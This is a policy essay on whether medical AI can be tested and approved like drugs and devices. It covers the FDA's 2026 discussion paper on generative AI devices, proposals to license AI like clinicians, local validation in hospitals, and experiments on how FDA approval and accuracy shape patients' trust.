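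Each of these differences could be one of degree or of kind. If drugs and devices have a milder form of the same problem, regulators can make their existing tests stricter or more frequent. If a difference leaves the usual test with nothing definite to measure, the analogy with drugs and devices fails and the AI tool needs another kind of proof.

### Software that changes after review

A hospital may run a different version of a program from the one researchers tested, as can happen with the software from the Swedish breast screening trial. Most drugs never change like this, but flu vaccines do. Manufacturers replace some of the strains in most years, and the FDA doesn't require a new trial showing that each year's vaccine prevents flu. It relies largely on earlier trials and on its knowledge of how the company makes the vaccine.

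The FDA handles some AI updates similarly, through a *predetermined change control plan*. The company describes in its application which changes it expects to make and how it will test them, and can then make those changes without applying again. Such plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorized them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

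Software that kept learning from each hospital's patients would be harder to review, because its copies would become different and there would be no single version to test. Helsedirektoratet, the Norwegian health directorate, noted that as of November 2024 the FDA had not approved any device that learns continuously. As long as authorized software changes only in steps, someone can test each version, so it differs from a drug only in degree.

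Many generative AI products run on another company's language model, which that company may update without asking the device maker. Drug companies also buy ingredients from suppliers, but they can check each batch against a chemical specification, and nobody can specify a language model as precisely. The FDA has asked how device makers could detect and respond to such updates, for example through contracts or technical controls.

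### The same software in a different hospital

A sepsis alert may work well in an emergency department and badly on a ward, or well in a teaching hospital and badly in a community one. Angus and colleagues point out that its effect also depends on how staff fit it into their work and what else competes for their attention.

Antibiotics have a similar problem. Resistance differs from place to place and changes over time, so hospital laboratories test bacteria from their own patients and regularly publish a table of which antibiotics work against them. Doctors still need trials to know that a drug can cure an infection, but they use the table to judge whether it is likely to do so in their hospital.

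Most drugs, however, work more consistently across hospitals than antibiotics do, because they act on human bodies, which differ less between hospitals than hospitals' data do. Software depends on the scanner, the way staff record symptoms and the codes the laboratory uses. A doctor can often foresee that a drug will suit a patient badly, for instance because his kidneys are failing, but she has no comparable way of noticing that a program is missing cases because her laboratory reports a blood test in an unusual format. The difference is one of degree, but it is large, so a doctor can infer less about performance in her own hospital from a program's national authorization than from a drug's approval.

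### The person using the tool

Angus and colleagues count the screen design and the user's training, along with the software, as part of the treatment they would test. An accurate alert does not help patients if nurses have learned to ignore it. But the results of drugs and devices can also depend on how people use them. The same implant can give better results when the surgeon has fitted hundreds of them, and patients get less from an inhaler if they breathe in at the wrong moment. Regulators review drugs and devices anyway, and Angus and colleagues acknowledge that there are accepted methods in health services research for evaluating complicated interventions.

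The effect of software that gives advice depends on how much the doctor trusts it, which is mostly not true of pills. A blood pressure pill works even if the doctor who prescribed it has doubts. Advice helps only if the doctor follows it when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. A trial of an advisory tool therefore measures the software and the participating doctors' trust together, and if those doctors trusted it too little, a good tool could look useless. Doctors need some trust in the tool before a trial can find a benefit, whereas the argument for proof assumes that evidence comes first and trust follows. The result may also not apply to doctors who trust the tool more or less than those in the trial.

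Tools that work without a clinician largely avoid this problem. IDx-DR gives the same result whatever the doctor thinks of it, although the patient still has to act on that result. In this respect, autonomous tools are the easiest to test the way companies test drugs, though they are often the riskiest.

### Software that nobody can explain

Many modern AI systems are too complex for anyone to explain in detail why they gave a particular answer, and some critics think this alone makes them unlike ordinary medicine. The philosopher Alex John London disagrees in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still don't fully understand how lithium steadies mood. They had reason to use these drugs because patients got better, and London thinks careful testing of accuracy can justify medical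 AI in the same way.

This seems right but incomplete, and Angus and colleagues partly agree. They distinguish between a model's mathematics, its observed behavior across many inputs, and its effect when clinicians use it. Knowing the mathematics may reveal little about clinical performance, and good results on old data don't guarantee better care. Only a study of clinicians using the model in practice can measure its effect.

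They also note that knowing how a treatment works helps doctors judge where else it will work. Doctors can do without that knowledge for a drug because one patient's body is much like another's, but they need it more for software, whose inputs vary between hospitals. So the comparison with drugs still holds for opaque software, though its opacity makes it harder to predict how its performance will vary between hospitals.

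### Answers to any question

IDx-DR returns one of two results, so researchers can count how often each is right. A chatbot can receive any question and may give different answers to the same one. Regulators usually test software on a representative sample of its inputs and outputs. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the FDA as saying that the range of inputs and outputs for generative AI "may be too large for such testing to be practical."

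A drug's effects vary from patient to patient, and a trial deals with this by averaging over many patients. A trial could average over a chatbot's varying answers too, but researchers would first have to agree on which questions to sample. They can define a patient population such as "adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy," but nobody knows in advance what people will ask a chatbot. *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* accordingly calls for special mechanisms to evaluate language models.

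Testing can miss rare errors. Suppose testers hold 3,000 conversations with a chatbot and find no dangerous answers. By a standard rule of thumb, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 3,000, or 1 in 1,000, so a million real conversations might contain up to 1,000 dangerous answers. Drug trials have the same limitation. A trial of 3,000 patients will usually miss a side effect that affects 1 in 10,000, so regulators keep collecting reports after approval. But the calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use. A drug trial can come reasonably close, while the designer of a chatbot test has to guess what people will ask.

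The closest parallel in drug regulation to a chatbot's unreviewed uses is off-label prescribing, in which doctors rely on their own judgment to prescribe an approved drug for a use the FDA never reviewed. A chatbot may have thousands of such uses, and the person judging them is often a patient. The use can also change during a conversation. According to Medical Economics, the AMA argued in letters about mental health chatbots that rules written for static products cannot account for a tool that moves from casual talk to something close to therapy in one session.

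Open-endedness therefore comes closest to making AI different in kind from a drug or a device, but it results from how companies design and sell a product, and they can restrict it. A company that sells a language model only for adjusting blood pressure medication can run an ordinary trial, because it has a definite group of patients and a definite outcome to measure. The analogy with drugs fails for a general medical assistant, though so far this mostly affects products that no regulator has reviewed. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

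### The FDA's discussion paper

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a discussion paper, not draft or final guidance. The agency published it on 18 August 2026 to collect comments. It proposes no policy change and leaves open whether the FDA already has the legal power to do what the paper describes. Formal policy may be years away. Covington notes that the FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and that the main guidance came years later.

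The FDA suggests judging each function of a device by how independently the software acts and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels of independence: giving information, directing someone to act, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting alone. *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) gives the example of a score for the risk of future heart disease, which is at the informational end, and an instruction to go to the emergency room, which directs action. The FDA is also considering whether the same output is riskier when it goes to a patient, who may be less able than a professional to notice that it is wrong.

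Before selling the device, the company would have to show in two stages that the device is competent. The FDA took the idea of showing competence from the way doctors qualify.

- *Benchmarking* means running the device on standard tests and datasets. The tests would cover whether it avoids dangerous behavior, whether it does its clinical task well, and whether it keeps doing so across different conditions. Devices that plan and carry out several steps on their own would face additional tests.
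- *Clinical confirmation* means checking the device on real patients' data or in conditions like those of real care. It could be as light as a test on old records or a "shadow deployment," in which the device runs alongside normal care without affecting it, or as demanding as a prospective clinical study.

According to the law firm WSGR, the company would have to test the finished product rather than the language model underneath, because instructions, safeguards and screen design all change how it behaves. Lenz says the two stages are essentially what device makers already call verification and validation, so much of this may be less new than it sounds.

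Benchmark results also need a standard to meet. The FDA suggests comparing many devices with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, or with "a median clinician in practice," according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). Whether the median is a high or low standard depends on the care a patient would otherwise get, which could be from a good doctor or no doctor at all. A program and a group of doctors with equal average accuracy can also carry unequal risks. Doctors make different mistakes, and a colleague may catch some of them, but copies of one program tend to make the same mistake on the same kind of patient. Digital Health Insights doubts that matching an average clinician would settle patients' uncertainty about safety.

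The FDA asks whether it could "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks in exchange for closer monitoring after sale. This is the proposal that matters most for the argument about trust. WSGR describes three kinds of monitoring: repeating the benchmarks on a schedule and after major updates, having independent clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watching for declining performance as patients or the software change.

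Testers can't foresee everything people will ask a chatbot, and real use would show them, which is a good reason to trade some testing before approval for monitoring afterward. But in Carpenter and colleagues' model of drug approval, companies test their products because the regulator can refuse them. The trade weakens that veto because a tool is harder to remove once hospitals have built their work around it, and the company has less reason to look for bad news. Early patients would also bear more of the uncertainty. Lenz, who advises device makers, writes that the FDA offered a similar trade in earlier guidance on other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

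### Licensing AI like a clinician

The FDA's idea of competence comes partly from proposals that go further. Bressman and colleagues proposed in 2025 that AI should earn a license as physicians do, with rigorous training before release and supervision in use. Bressman presented this as an alternative to the FDA's current pathways rather than a step-by-step guide, and complained that AI tools are "sort of skirting any actual regulatory oversight," according to an article on the blog Awesome Capital (2026). Angus and colleagues also mention that states could one day license AI agents as digital physicians.

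Licensing suits open-ended work. Examiners test a sample of a new doctor's knowledge, senior doctors watch her work for years, and patients accept her license as a sign that she can handle cases the exams didn't cover. Doctors don't have to pass randomized trials, as drugs usually do, but licensing keeps the part of drug approval that matters for trust, because an outsider still vouches for something patients can't judge.

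Exams are a weaker test of software than of doctors because they rely partly on people resembling each other. A doctor who can explain a rare drug interaction can almost certainly read a dosage correctly, so examiners needn't check. Software that explains the interaction may still misread the dosage, so examiners would have to test many skills they take for granted in people. The supervision that junior doctors receive is also harder to apply to software. A junior doctor sees a limited number of patients in a year, while a licensed program could reach millions before a supervisor noticed a pattern of errors.

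The AMA's *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don't call it doctor* distinguishes AI as a tool from the practice of medicine. Yet a resolution its delegates considered in June 2026 called for the association to study the licensure of AI that performs clinical functions, and for "transparent, auditable data demonstrating safety and efficacy" (quoted in Awesome Capital, 2026). The association evidently wants this evidence whether or not AI is considered a clinician.

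### Evidence in proportion to risk

In February 2026, the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI) published the conclusions of a workshop with health systems, insurers, technology developers, investors, academics and federal agencies. Participants thought the evidence a tool needs should depend on its risk. Software that shows blood pressure readings to a doctor might need only a review of past cases, while software that starts treatment on its own might need prospective monitoring and minimum safety limits. American device law already sorts products by risk, so this refines the existing approach.

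They proposed a less familiar comparison, in which AI should have to beat the care patients actually receive rather than the care guidelines describe. Nearly half of US adults have high blood pressure, and only one in four of them has it under control. Suppose an autonomous program controlled it in 40% of patients and a specialist in 60%. The program would fail a comparison with the specialist, but it would control blood pressure in 15 more of every 100 patients than ordinary care does.

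This is a sensible way to decide whether a tool does good, but it could lead to uneven standards. PHTI reports that academic hospitals may expect a tool to match existing care and pass a local check, whereas poorer health systems may accept weaker evidence because their alternatives are worse. Patients in the poorer systems would then get the less proven tools. Patients who have experienced discrimination already trust hospitals less with AI, and some could reasonably see this as further discrimination.

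Workshop participants also discussed approving a method instead of a product. Once a company had shown that its rules for adjusting medication were safe, developers of later products would only have to show that those products followed the same rules. Participants thought a new trial for every version was infeasible, and this approach would avoid that. But as with 510(k) clearance, gaps in the original evidence could pass from one product to the next.

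### Checking the tool in each hospital

Local validation addresses the problem of variation most directly. *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* argues that recurrent local monitoring should be central to health AI. At a meeting of the FDA's advisory committee on digital health, Peter Elkin of the University at Buffalo said local governance was probably more important than national governance, according to RAPS. But Angus and colleagues report that Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner who co-wrote the FDA paper, does not believe any US health system can validate an AI algorithm in clinical use.

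Part of the difficulty is the number of patients needed. If its retinal software has a true sensitivity of about 87%, a clinic would need about 174 patients with the disease to measure that figure to within five percentage points. To find them, it would have to pay an expert to examine everyone.

| Share of the clinic's patients with the disease | Patients an expert must examine |
|---|---|
| 20% | About 870 |
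| 5% | About 3,480 |

The IDx-DR trial analyzed 819 people, so even the first clinic would in effect have to repeat it. A large hospital group might manage that, but a small practice could not. According to 24x7, the American Hospital Association has told the FDA that limited infrastructure and resources make it hard for hospitals to monitor AI devices, and it wants oversight after sale to focus on the riskier ones.

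A rougher check is much cheaper and may be enough, because a hospital can discover that a tool has failed without measuring its performance precisely. If a sepsis model that should catch 80% of cases catches only a third, it will find about 13 of 40 sick patients instead of 32, a gap large enough to see without a statistician. Hospitals could have used a check like this on Epic's sepsis model. It wouldn't reveal a modest decline, but that would also be less dangerous.

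One PHTI participant thought that every organization would ideally validate locally, but that unrealistic demands for evidence could deny care to those who need it most. Small hospitals do face this risk, but it is a better reason to share the work of validation than to skip it.

### What doctors and industry told the FDA

The FDA received more than 500 comments on the discussion paper, and their advice differed widely, according to RAPS's *Stakeholders offer competing views on FDA's regulatory approach*. Provider groups argued that developers should be accountable for the safety and performance of generative AI devices because developers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). But developers also have the most to gain from a good result, so giving them the duty to test makes outside review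 more necessary. The AMA called for oversight that is proportionate to risk, protects patients and still supports innovation.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business federation, accepted the two scales in principle but objected to much of the detail. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), it asked for objective criteria and worked examples, because two companies might otherwise classify similar devices differently. It warned that sharp category boundaries would tempt companies to design around the boundaries instead of the risks. It also didn't want the FDA to presume that a tool is riskier just because patients use it.

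The Chamber prefers tests of specific tasks, such as gathering information from a patient or recognizing an emergency, to claims of general "competency," which it thinks could imply humanlike ability. It has a commercial interest in narrower requirements, but its preference is probably right for trust as well. A patient who hears that a program is "competent" may expect as much from it as from a doctor. She would learn what the testers found if she heard instead that it "correctly recognized 95 of 100 emergencies."

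Industry and doctors have disagreed about whether the FDA's existing rules are adequate for generative AI. After the agency's advisory committee discussed the technology in November 2024, the device makers' association AdvaMed said the FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology said the agency needed to update its pathways (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*).

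### The cost of waiting

Some doctors think current rules already keep too much useful AI from American patients. In RealClearHealth's *The FDA's AI Double-Talk*, Dreyer and Hillis, two doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital, point out that an AI tool for detecting skin cancer in primary care reached Europe and Australia three years before the United States. Harrison.ai's chest x-ray program can report 124 findings abroad but only five in America. Dreyer and Hillis disclose ties to Harrison.ai through board service and research. The FDA had rejected the company's petition for an alternative pathway.

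They write that 97% of AI devices for ophthalmology were available in the European Union and 8% in the United States, and that the FDA had authorized one of 26 AI products for digital pathology on sale in Europe and Britain. These figures appear to come from two reviews of the published evidence on such products, and the reviews change what the figures suggest.

The ophthalmology figures fit a 2025 scoping review of 36 devices by Ong and colleagues, where 97% would be 35 devices and 8% would be three. Ong and colleagues found no peer-reviewed evidence for about a fifth of the devices. The pathology figure fits *Public evidence on AI products for digital pathology* (2024), in which Matthews and colleagues found 26 products on the European and British markets. Companies had certified 24 of them themselves, under older European rules that did not require an outside body to check them. Only 11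 of the 26 had been tested in a peer-reviewed study on data that did not come from the developer.

So the gap partly reflects how much checking each system required. It doesn't show that European regulators examined the same evidence faster, and some companies may never have applied to the FDA. The figures also don't show whether European patients benefited from these products. If they did, Americans lost something by waiting, as Peltzman argued about drugs, but if many of the products were poor, the delay protected Americans. Most of the products lacked the kind of evidence needed to tell which was the case.

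The objection is strongest where patients would otherwise get no care. Dreyer and Hillis describe a Utah program in which an autonomous system helps renew prescriptions for chronic conditions, and note that more than 40 million rural Americans live in areas with too few primary care doctors. A year's delay harms these patients more than it harms patients of a city hospital. But Dreyer and Hillis ask for a better-calibrated combination of review before sale and monitoring afterwards, and say explicitly that they don't want less oversight.

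### Who runs the test and who sees the result

People can base their trust on a test only if someone other than the seller ran or checked it and they or their advisers can find out the result. The proposed alternatives to drug-style review differ more in how well they meet these two conditions than in scientific rigor.

| Substitute | Who would test or check | Who would learn the result |
|---|---|---|
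| FDA competency assessment | The company, with FDA review and possibly outside testers | The FDA, which normally publishes a summary |
| Monitoring after sale | Undecided; much of it could fall to the company | Undecided |
| Licensing | A licensing body and supervisors | The public, if the body reports what it finds |
| Approval of a method | A regulator or a purchaser | The public only if the tester publishes |
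| Local validation | The hospital | Usually only the hospital |

Competency assessment and licensing still include an independent test. Eglovitch quotes the FDA's description of two recent studies that favor regulation modeled on medical training, and both include public reporting. Monitoring can replace some testing before sale and still be independent if outside clinicians review the samples and the regulator publishes what they find. If the company monitors itself and reports in confidence, patients have to rely on what the company tells them.

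If the test questions in a benchmark are public, a company can train its software on them, and a high score is then weak evidence that the software works. The FDA has asked whether independent bodies could hold test data that developers never see. Medical licensing examiners already keep their questions secret, while anyone can find out who has a license. The agency is also considering confidential files in which the developer of a language model would describe it to reviewers. These would help the FDA judge a device, but doctors could not read them.

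Local validation is independent of the seller and tests whether the tool works where a doctor practices, which is what she most needs to know. But a hospital that finds a serious fault may tell only the vendor, while other hospitals go on using the tool. Angus and colleagues want a nationally representative network of health systems that would share data on the tools they deploy and eventually run fast comparative studies. Small clinics could then learn from tests they could not afford to run themselves.

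## What experiments show about approval, accuracy and patient trust

Test results can raise patients' trust only if patients know about them and care. Researchers have studied whether patients care by describing medical AI to people and randomly varying what the description includes, such as the AI's accuracy or FDA status. Most of these experiments involve patients or the general public rather than clinicians, and the tools in them are imaginary.

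### How a conjoint experiment works

If a pollster asks patients whether FDA approval matters to them, most will probably say yes, because they don't have to give anything up to say so. The AMA's survey of physicians had the same weakness. A conjoint experiment makes people choose between options that are each better in some ways and worse in others, so their choices show what they would give up.

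Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues ran an experiment with 3,000 US adults in December 2024, reported in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Participants imagined visiting a medical facility about a rash that could be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. In every visit, a booth photographed the rash, AI gave an initial diagnosis, and the cost was the same. Each participant saw six pairs of visits and chose the one they preferred in each pair. They also rated how much they would trust each diagnosis, from 1 to 5.

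A computer randomly set six features of each visit: the AI's accuracy compared with doctors, the data it had learned from, whether a clinician was present, and whether the AI had FDA approval, a certificate from the local hospital, or one from the Mayo Clinic, a famous American medical center. In one example pair, the first visit had a clinician in the room and AI that was more accurate than a specialist. This AI had a local certificate but no FDA approval, and it had learned mostly from data on white, male and wealthy people. The second visit had no clinician, and its AI was FDA-approved and about as accurate as a general practitioner, with no information about the data it had learned from.

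The computer set the features independently, so visits with FDA approval were on average the same as visits without it in every other respect. The difference in how often people chose the two kinds of visit is therefore the average effect of approval. People chose one visit from each pair, or half of all visits, so an effect of 11.1 percentage points means that they chose about 56% of the visits with approval and 44% of those without.

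### Accuracy, approval and a clinician in the room

| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Effect on the chance of choosing it (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 |
| AI as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 |
| AI as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 |
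| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 |
| AI trained on representative data | No information about the data | +11.9 |
| FDA approval | No approval | +11.1 |
| Mayo Clinic certification | No certification | +11.1 |
| Local hospital certification | No certification | +7.8 |
| AI trained on mostly white, male and wealthy people | No information about the data | No significant effect |

FDA approval of the AI made people more likely to choose a visit, as the argument for proof predicts. Bracic and colleagues emphasize that accuracy mattered more, with above-specialist performance nearly three times as important as approval. That ratio is correct for the comparison they made, but it depends heavily on their baseline, an AI that performed worse than a general practitioner, which few clinics would knowingly offer.

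If the baseline is instead AI as accurate as a general practitioner, matching a specialist adds only 5.7 points and beating one adds 13.4. Approval adds 11.1 points, about as much as a large, realistic improvement in accuracy.

We can also add the effects of accuracy and approval together. Compared with an unapproved tool that is worse than a general practitioner, an unapproved tool that is better than a specialist gains 32.5 points. An approved tool that is only as good as a general practitioner gains about 30.2 points, 19.1 for its accuracy and 11.1 for its approval. On this estimate, people would like these two tools almost equally, although the first is much more accurate. They would prefer an approved tool that matched a specialist to either one, since it would gain 35.9 points.

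These sums are only a rough guide, because each effect is an average over all the other features and the design can't show how particular features work together. Approval might add much less for someone who already knows that the AI beats specialists than for someone considering a mediocre tool. The three endorsements add up to 30 points, which is probably too high, since people learn less from a second endorsement than from the first. A 2.3-point gap between two sums is too small to show a real preference.

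A patient could reasonably value a seal of approval as highly as better diagnosis. Outside the experiment, she would have reason to doubt an accuracy claim that no outsider had reviewed, and she might prefer a claim of lower accuracy that somebody had checked. We can't tell from the experiment whether participants reasoned this way, because it presented every tool's accuracy as fact.

A clinician's presence mattered more than any single endorsement. FDA approval and local certification together (18.9 points) would only just make up for the clinician's absence. Bracic and colleagues point out that this is a problem for autonomous tools, whose main promise is to reach patients with no clinician nearby. But those patients face a different choice from the one in the experiment, because their alternative to the AI may be no visit at all.

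Local certification had the smallest effect of the three endorsements, even though it is the only one that shows whether the tool works where the patient is being treated. The Mayo Clinic's endorsement had the same effect as the FDA's. Bracic and colleagues used the Mayo Clinic to represent a proposed national network of "assurance laboratories," which would test AI for its developers. A new, unknown laboratory might reassure people much less than a famous hospital.

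The result for biased data is more worrying if trust should follow the evidence. AI can be less accurate on some skin tones than others, so a patient with a rash has reason to care whether the training data included people like her. Yet participants who learned that the data were skewed were no less likely to choose the visit than those who were told nothing. The second group may have already assumed the data were skewed, which would be reasonable. Or perhaps the warning meant little to those who received it, in which case telling patients about a known weakness would not lower their trust as it should.

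Participants' trust ratings closely followed their choices. The one notable difference was that accuracy equal to a general practitioner's raised trust more than a clinician's presence did, though the two had about the same effect on choice. Participants gave the ratings after choosing, so some may have adjusted them to fit the visit they had just picked.

Other experiments of this kind also tend to find that performance matters most. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, reviewed 27 studies from several countries, covering 30 uses of AI. Effectiveness was the most important feature in 17 of the 30. The experiments most often included usability features, such as how the tool presents its results, but the format of the results was the least important feature in nine of the 30. Because the studies defined their features differently, it is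 safer to compare the rankings of features within each study than to compare how much a feature mattered across studies.

### Whether approval raises trust or reduces doubt

Bracic and colleagues told participants when a tool was *not* approved. A real patient is more likely to see a label that either mentions approval or leaves it out. Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, tested such labels on 340 US patients. The labels described an imaginary smartwatch app that checks for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to blood clots. Participants imagined their own provider had recommended it.

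The labels varied in eight kinds of information. Each participant took part in two experiments. In one, they compared 16 pairs of labels and said which device they would trust more and which they would be more likely to use. In the other, they read four labels one at a time and rated how much they agreed with statements such as "I would trust the results from this AI device."

The table shows results for four of the eight kinds of information. The first two columns of figures give the effect in percentage points when people compared two labels. The other columns give odds ratios from the ratings of single labels, where a figure above 1 means people tended to agree more, or were more likely to use the device. An asterisk marks results that could easily be due to chance.

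| Information on the label | Trust it more (pairs) | More likely to use it (pairs) | Would trust results | Would have doubts | Would use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory approval | +19.3 | +13.3 | 1.26* | 0.61 | 1.73 |
| High rather than low accuracy | +16.6 | +14.9 | 1.48 | 0.77 | 1.59 |
| Provider checks the results | +15.5 | +17.9 | 1.21* | 0.80* | 1.47 |
| Endorsement by medical experts | +7.3 | +9.0 | 1.30 | 0.89* | 1.17* |

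When people compared two labels, approval had the largest effect on trust of all eight kinds of information. When they rated one label at a time, approval did not clearly raise their agreement that they would trust the results. The odds of a higher rating were 26% higher, but the plausible range ran from 2% lower to 64% higher. Approval did clearly reduce their doubts and raise their intention to use the device. It also reduced the odds of wanting a second opinion by 37%.

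Part of the reason may be statistical. Zhu and colleagues held constant how believable people found the label when they estimated the effect of approval on trust. But approval itself made the label more believable, raising the odds of a higher credibility rating by 55%. If approval increases trust partly by making the label's other claims more credible, their estimate leaves out that part of the effect, and the true effect on trust is probably larger than 26%.

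People can also trust a result and still doubt it. In 71% of the ratings, people agreed that they would trust the results, and in 44% they agreed that they would have doubts, so in at least one rating in seven they must have agreed with both. Someone might use the watch and still worry about it, and approval seems to have eased that worry. Being content without a second opinion is also close to trust, if trust means relying on something one cannot fully check. One uncertain figure is therefore not enough to conclude that approval left trust unchanged.

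The labels said whether researchers had validated the AI internally, which usually means on data like those used to develop it, or externally, on data from elsewhere. External validation is much stronger evidence that a tool will work on new patients, but it raised trust by only 2.8 points when people compared labels and had no detectable effect on any of the ratings of single labels. Zhu and colleagues suggest that such details are too abstract for most patients, and that the mention of testing and the provider's recommendation may already have reassured them.

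Patients in this experiment responded to a seal and to an accuracy figure, but hardly at all to the quality of the evidence behind the figure. If that holds more widely, a company that runs a better trial will gain patients' trust only if a regulator or a doctor conveys the trial's quality in a way patients notice.

The small sample came from a registry of people who had volunteered for health research, and 78% of participants had at least a bachelor's degree. Approval mattered more to those who were better at reading health information, so its effect on the general public could be smaller.

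### What patients made of AI fact labels

Such labels are sometimes called AI fact labels, after the labels on food and over-the-counter medicines. In *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels*, Yoo, Stroud and colleagues (2025) showed 18 patients two prototypes and interviewed them as they read. One label was for an FDA-cleared watch app that detects atrial fibrillation. The other was for software that warns surgeons when a patient's blood pressure may drop, and included a statement that the FDA had not authorized the software.

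Half of the patients said regulatory status raised or lowered their trust. One said that learning the surgical tool lacked approval had "taken a lot of the wind out of my sails." The two tools differed in many other ways, so this wasn't a controlled comparison, but the result is consistent with the experiments.

The interviews also show that patients can misread approval. Many did not understand the term "510(k)", but they took it to mean that the FDA had reviewed the product, and that was enough for them. The label described clearance as a sign that the app was safe and effective, although 510(k) clearance is based on a comparison with a device already on sale. Once they saw that the tool had approval, some patients stopped evaluating it and relied on the seal in place of the rest of the label, including the parts about what the tool could not do.

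Other patients looked more closely at accuracy. One said she probably wouldn't trust a tool that was less than 75% accurate. Another, seeing an accuracy of 88%, asked what happened to the other 12%. The watch app's accuracy figure of 84% was the share of its alerts that were correct, which is easy to confuse with the share of cases it catches.

Disclosing limits did not put patients off. Several liked a screen that explained what researchers had not yet tested, and one said she would be skeptical of anything that claimed to be 100% accurate. This is encouraging, because a company might fear that an honest label would drive customers away. But these patients were discussing a label with a researcher and had no decision to make.

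A few patients didn't want a label. They preferred to have a doctor explain the tool, and one expected to misinterpret what she read. She also said one of her first questions would be whether insurance would pay. Others wanted the label to lead to a conversation with their doctor, or to come with a consent form to sign before surgery.

### When a doctor says the AI is proven

The experiments with labels and rash visits asked people to choose between AI tools, while Robertson, Woods and colleagues had them choose between AI and a human specialist in *Diverse patients’ attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* (2023). In early 2021, they asked 2,675 US adults to imagine that their primary care doctor suspected either leukemia or sleep apnea and offered a choice between Dr. Williams, a specialist, and Med-X, a clinic where AI would do the whole analysis. Insurance would cover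 only one of them.

Some participants, chosen at random, also read that the doctor said studies in leading journals had proved the AI more accurate than specialists. This is probably the most direct test of whether telling patients about proof changes what they do. The statement raised the odds of choosing the AI by 48%, which would move the share choosing it from about 42% to 52%. That is a substantial effect for one sentence, but nearly half of those told the AI was more accurate would still have chosen the human.

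Robertson and colleagues first interviewed 24 patients in Arizona. Most said they would see only the oncologist, even though the AI laboratory was more accurate. Some doubted that AI could take account of their own situation, and some recalled technology that had failed them.

Two other changes also made people more likely to choose AI. The odds rose by 25% when the doctor said she had long recommended the AI clinic to all her patients and that the nurse had already confirmed available appointments. They rose by 27% when the AI clinic offered 45 minutes with a trained counselor who would listen to the patient. Each effect is about six percentage points, a little over half that of proven accuracy, though neither change gives the patient any information about whether the diagnosis will be right.

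The doctor's recommendation included her opinion, a suggestion that other patients had already accepted the AI, and a convenient appointment. The message about proof also came from the doctor, so the experiment can't show whether patients responded to the studies or to their doctor's belief in them.

Robertson and colleagues were surprised that people were no more willing to choose AI when the doctor promised to explain the results and work them into her own opinion. This appears to conflict with the other two experiments, where human involvement mattered a great deal. But the promise covered the results "from either clinic," so it made the human specialist more attractive too. It could have moved people toward AI only if they valued the promise more for AI than for a specialist.

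### Trust in a doctor who uses AI

Patients seldom choose between AI tools. More often their doctor uses one, and they may or may not find out. Several experiments suggest that finding out lowers their trust in the doctor.

In *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients’ Trust* (2025), Chen and Cui gave 1,762 US adults a description of a doctor with average experience and expertise in June 2024. Some descriptions did not mention AI. Others said the doctor did not use AI such as ChatGPT, used it moderately or used it extensively when assessing symptoms and deciding on treatment. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's intention to seek help from the doctor averaged 0.50 when the description did not mention AI, 0.34 with moderate use and 0.30 with extensive use. People also trusted the doctor less, both as a person and as a professional, when the doctor used AI.

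The doctor who did not use AI at all got the highest score, 0.63. If people had already assumed that doctors don't use AI, being told so should have made little difference. Perhaps they suspected that an ordinary doctor might use it, or perhaps the mention of ChatGPT made them think of its risks, so they were glad the doctor didn't use it.

This experiment is a poor test of how people feel about medical AI in general because it named ChatGPT, which its makers did not design as a diagnostic device. A patient could reasonably think less of a doctor who used it extensively to choose treatments, and Chen and Cui say that such skepticism may reflect valid concerns. If so, the fall in trust is partly what advocates of proof would expect, since participants heard nothing to suggest that anyone had tested ChatGPT for this use.

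Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, found smaller effects in a study that did not name a product. They showed 1,276 US adults advertisements for fictitious family doctors, some of which said the doctor used AI.

| Advertisement | Trustworthiness (1–5) | Willingness to make an appointment (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 3.88 | 3.61 |
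| AI for administration | 3.66 | 3.32 |
| AI for diagnosis | 3.62 | 3.16 |
| AI for treatment | 3.61 | 3.15 |

Even AI for administration made the doctor seem less trustworthy, less competent and less empathetic, and there were no significant differences between the three uses. This is odd if patients want more proof where mistakes could do more harm, since a scheduling error matters far less than a treatment error. The result for administration also differs from polls in which most patients are comfortable with AI taking notes. An advertisement that mentions AI may suggest that the doctor wants to spend less time with patients, whatever the software does. Reis and colleagues list reduced contact with the doctor, overreliance on AI, data protection and rising costs as possible reasons for the skepticism.

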